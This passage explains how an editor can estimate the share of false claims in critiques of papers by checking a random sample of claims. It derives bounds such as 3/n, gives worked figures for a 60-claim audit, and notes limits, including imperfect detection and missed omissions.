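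The random sample shows how many false claims remain after the other checks. The editor picks claims at random from those that survived, preferably no more than one per critique because errors may cluster, and compares each with its paper. If a share p of the claims are false, the chance of finding no errors in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the editor finds no errors in n claims, then, with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3/n.

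The number of claims the editor can check depends on how long each one takes. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes each, but that included rating significance and evidence. Five minutes per claim seems plausible if the editor is given the relevant passage, which would allow 60 checks in five hours. Finding no errors in those 60 would put the error rate below about 5%, so up to 50 of 1,000 claims could still be false.

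If the editor finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 8% for 60 claims. With two errors it is 6.3/n, or about 10%. A critic with the 5.5% error rate that King and Worthington measured would show no errors in a 60-claim audit only about 3% of the time.

These limits assume that the editor recognises every false claim. An editor who catches only 80% of them should divide the limit by 0.8, which turns 5% into about 6%. The critic also mustn't know which claims the editor will check, so the editor should draw the sample after the critic has finished.

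If the decision to reject a paper depends on a single claim, the editor should check that claim even if it falls outside the sample, because a low average error rate doesn't make every claim safe to act on.

Sampling claims also can't measure what the critiques left out. For that, someone has to read a random sample of papers in full and compare them with their critiques, which takes hours per paper. By the same formula, finding no serious omission in 20 papers would show only that fewer than about 14% of the critiques have one.
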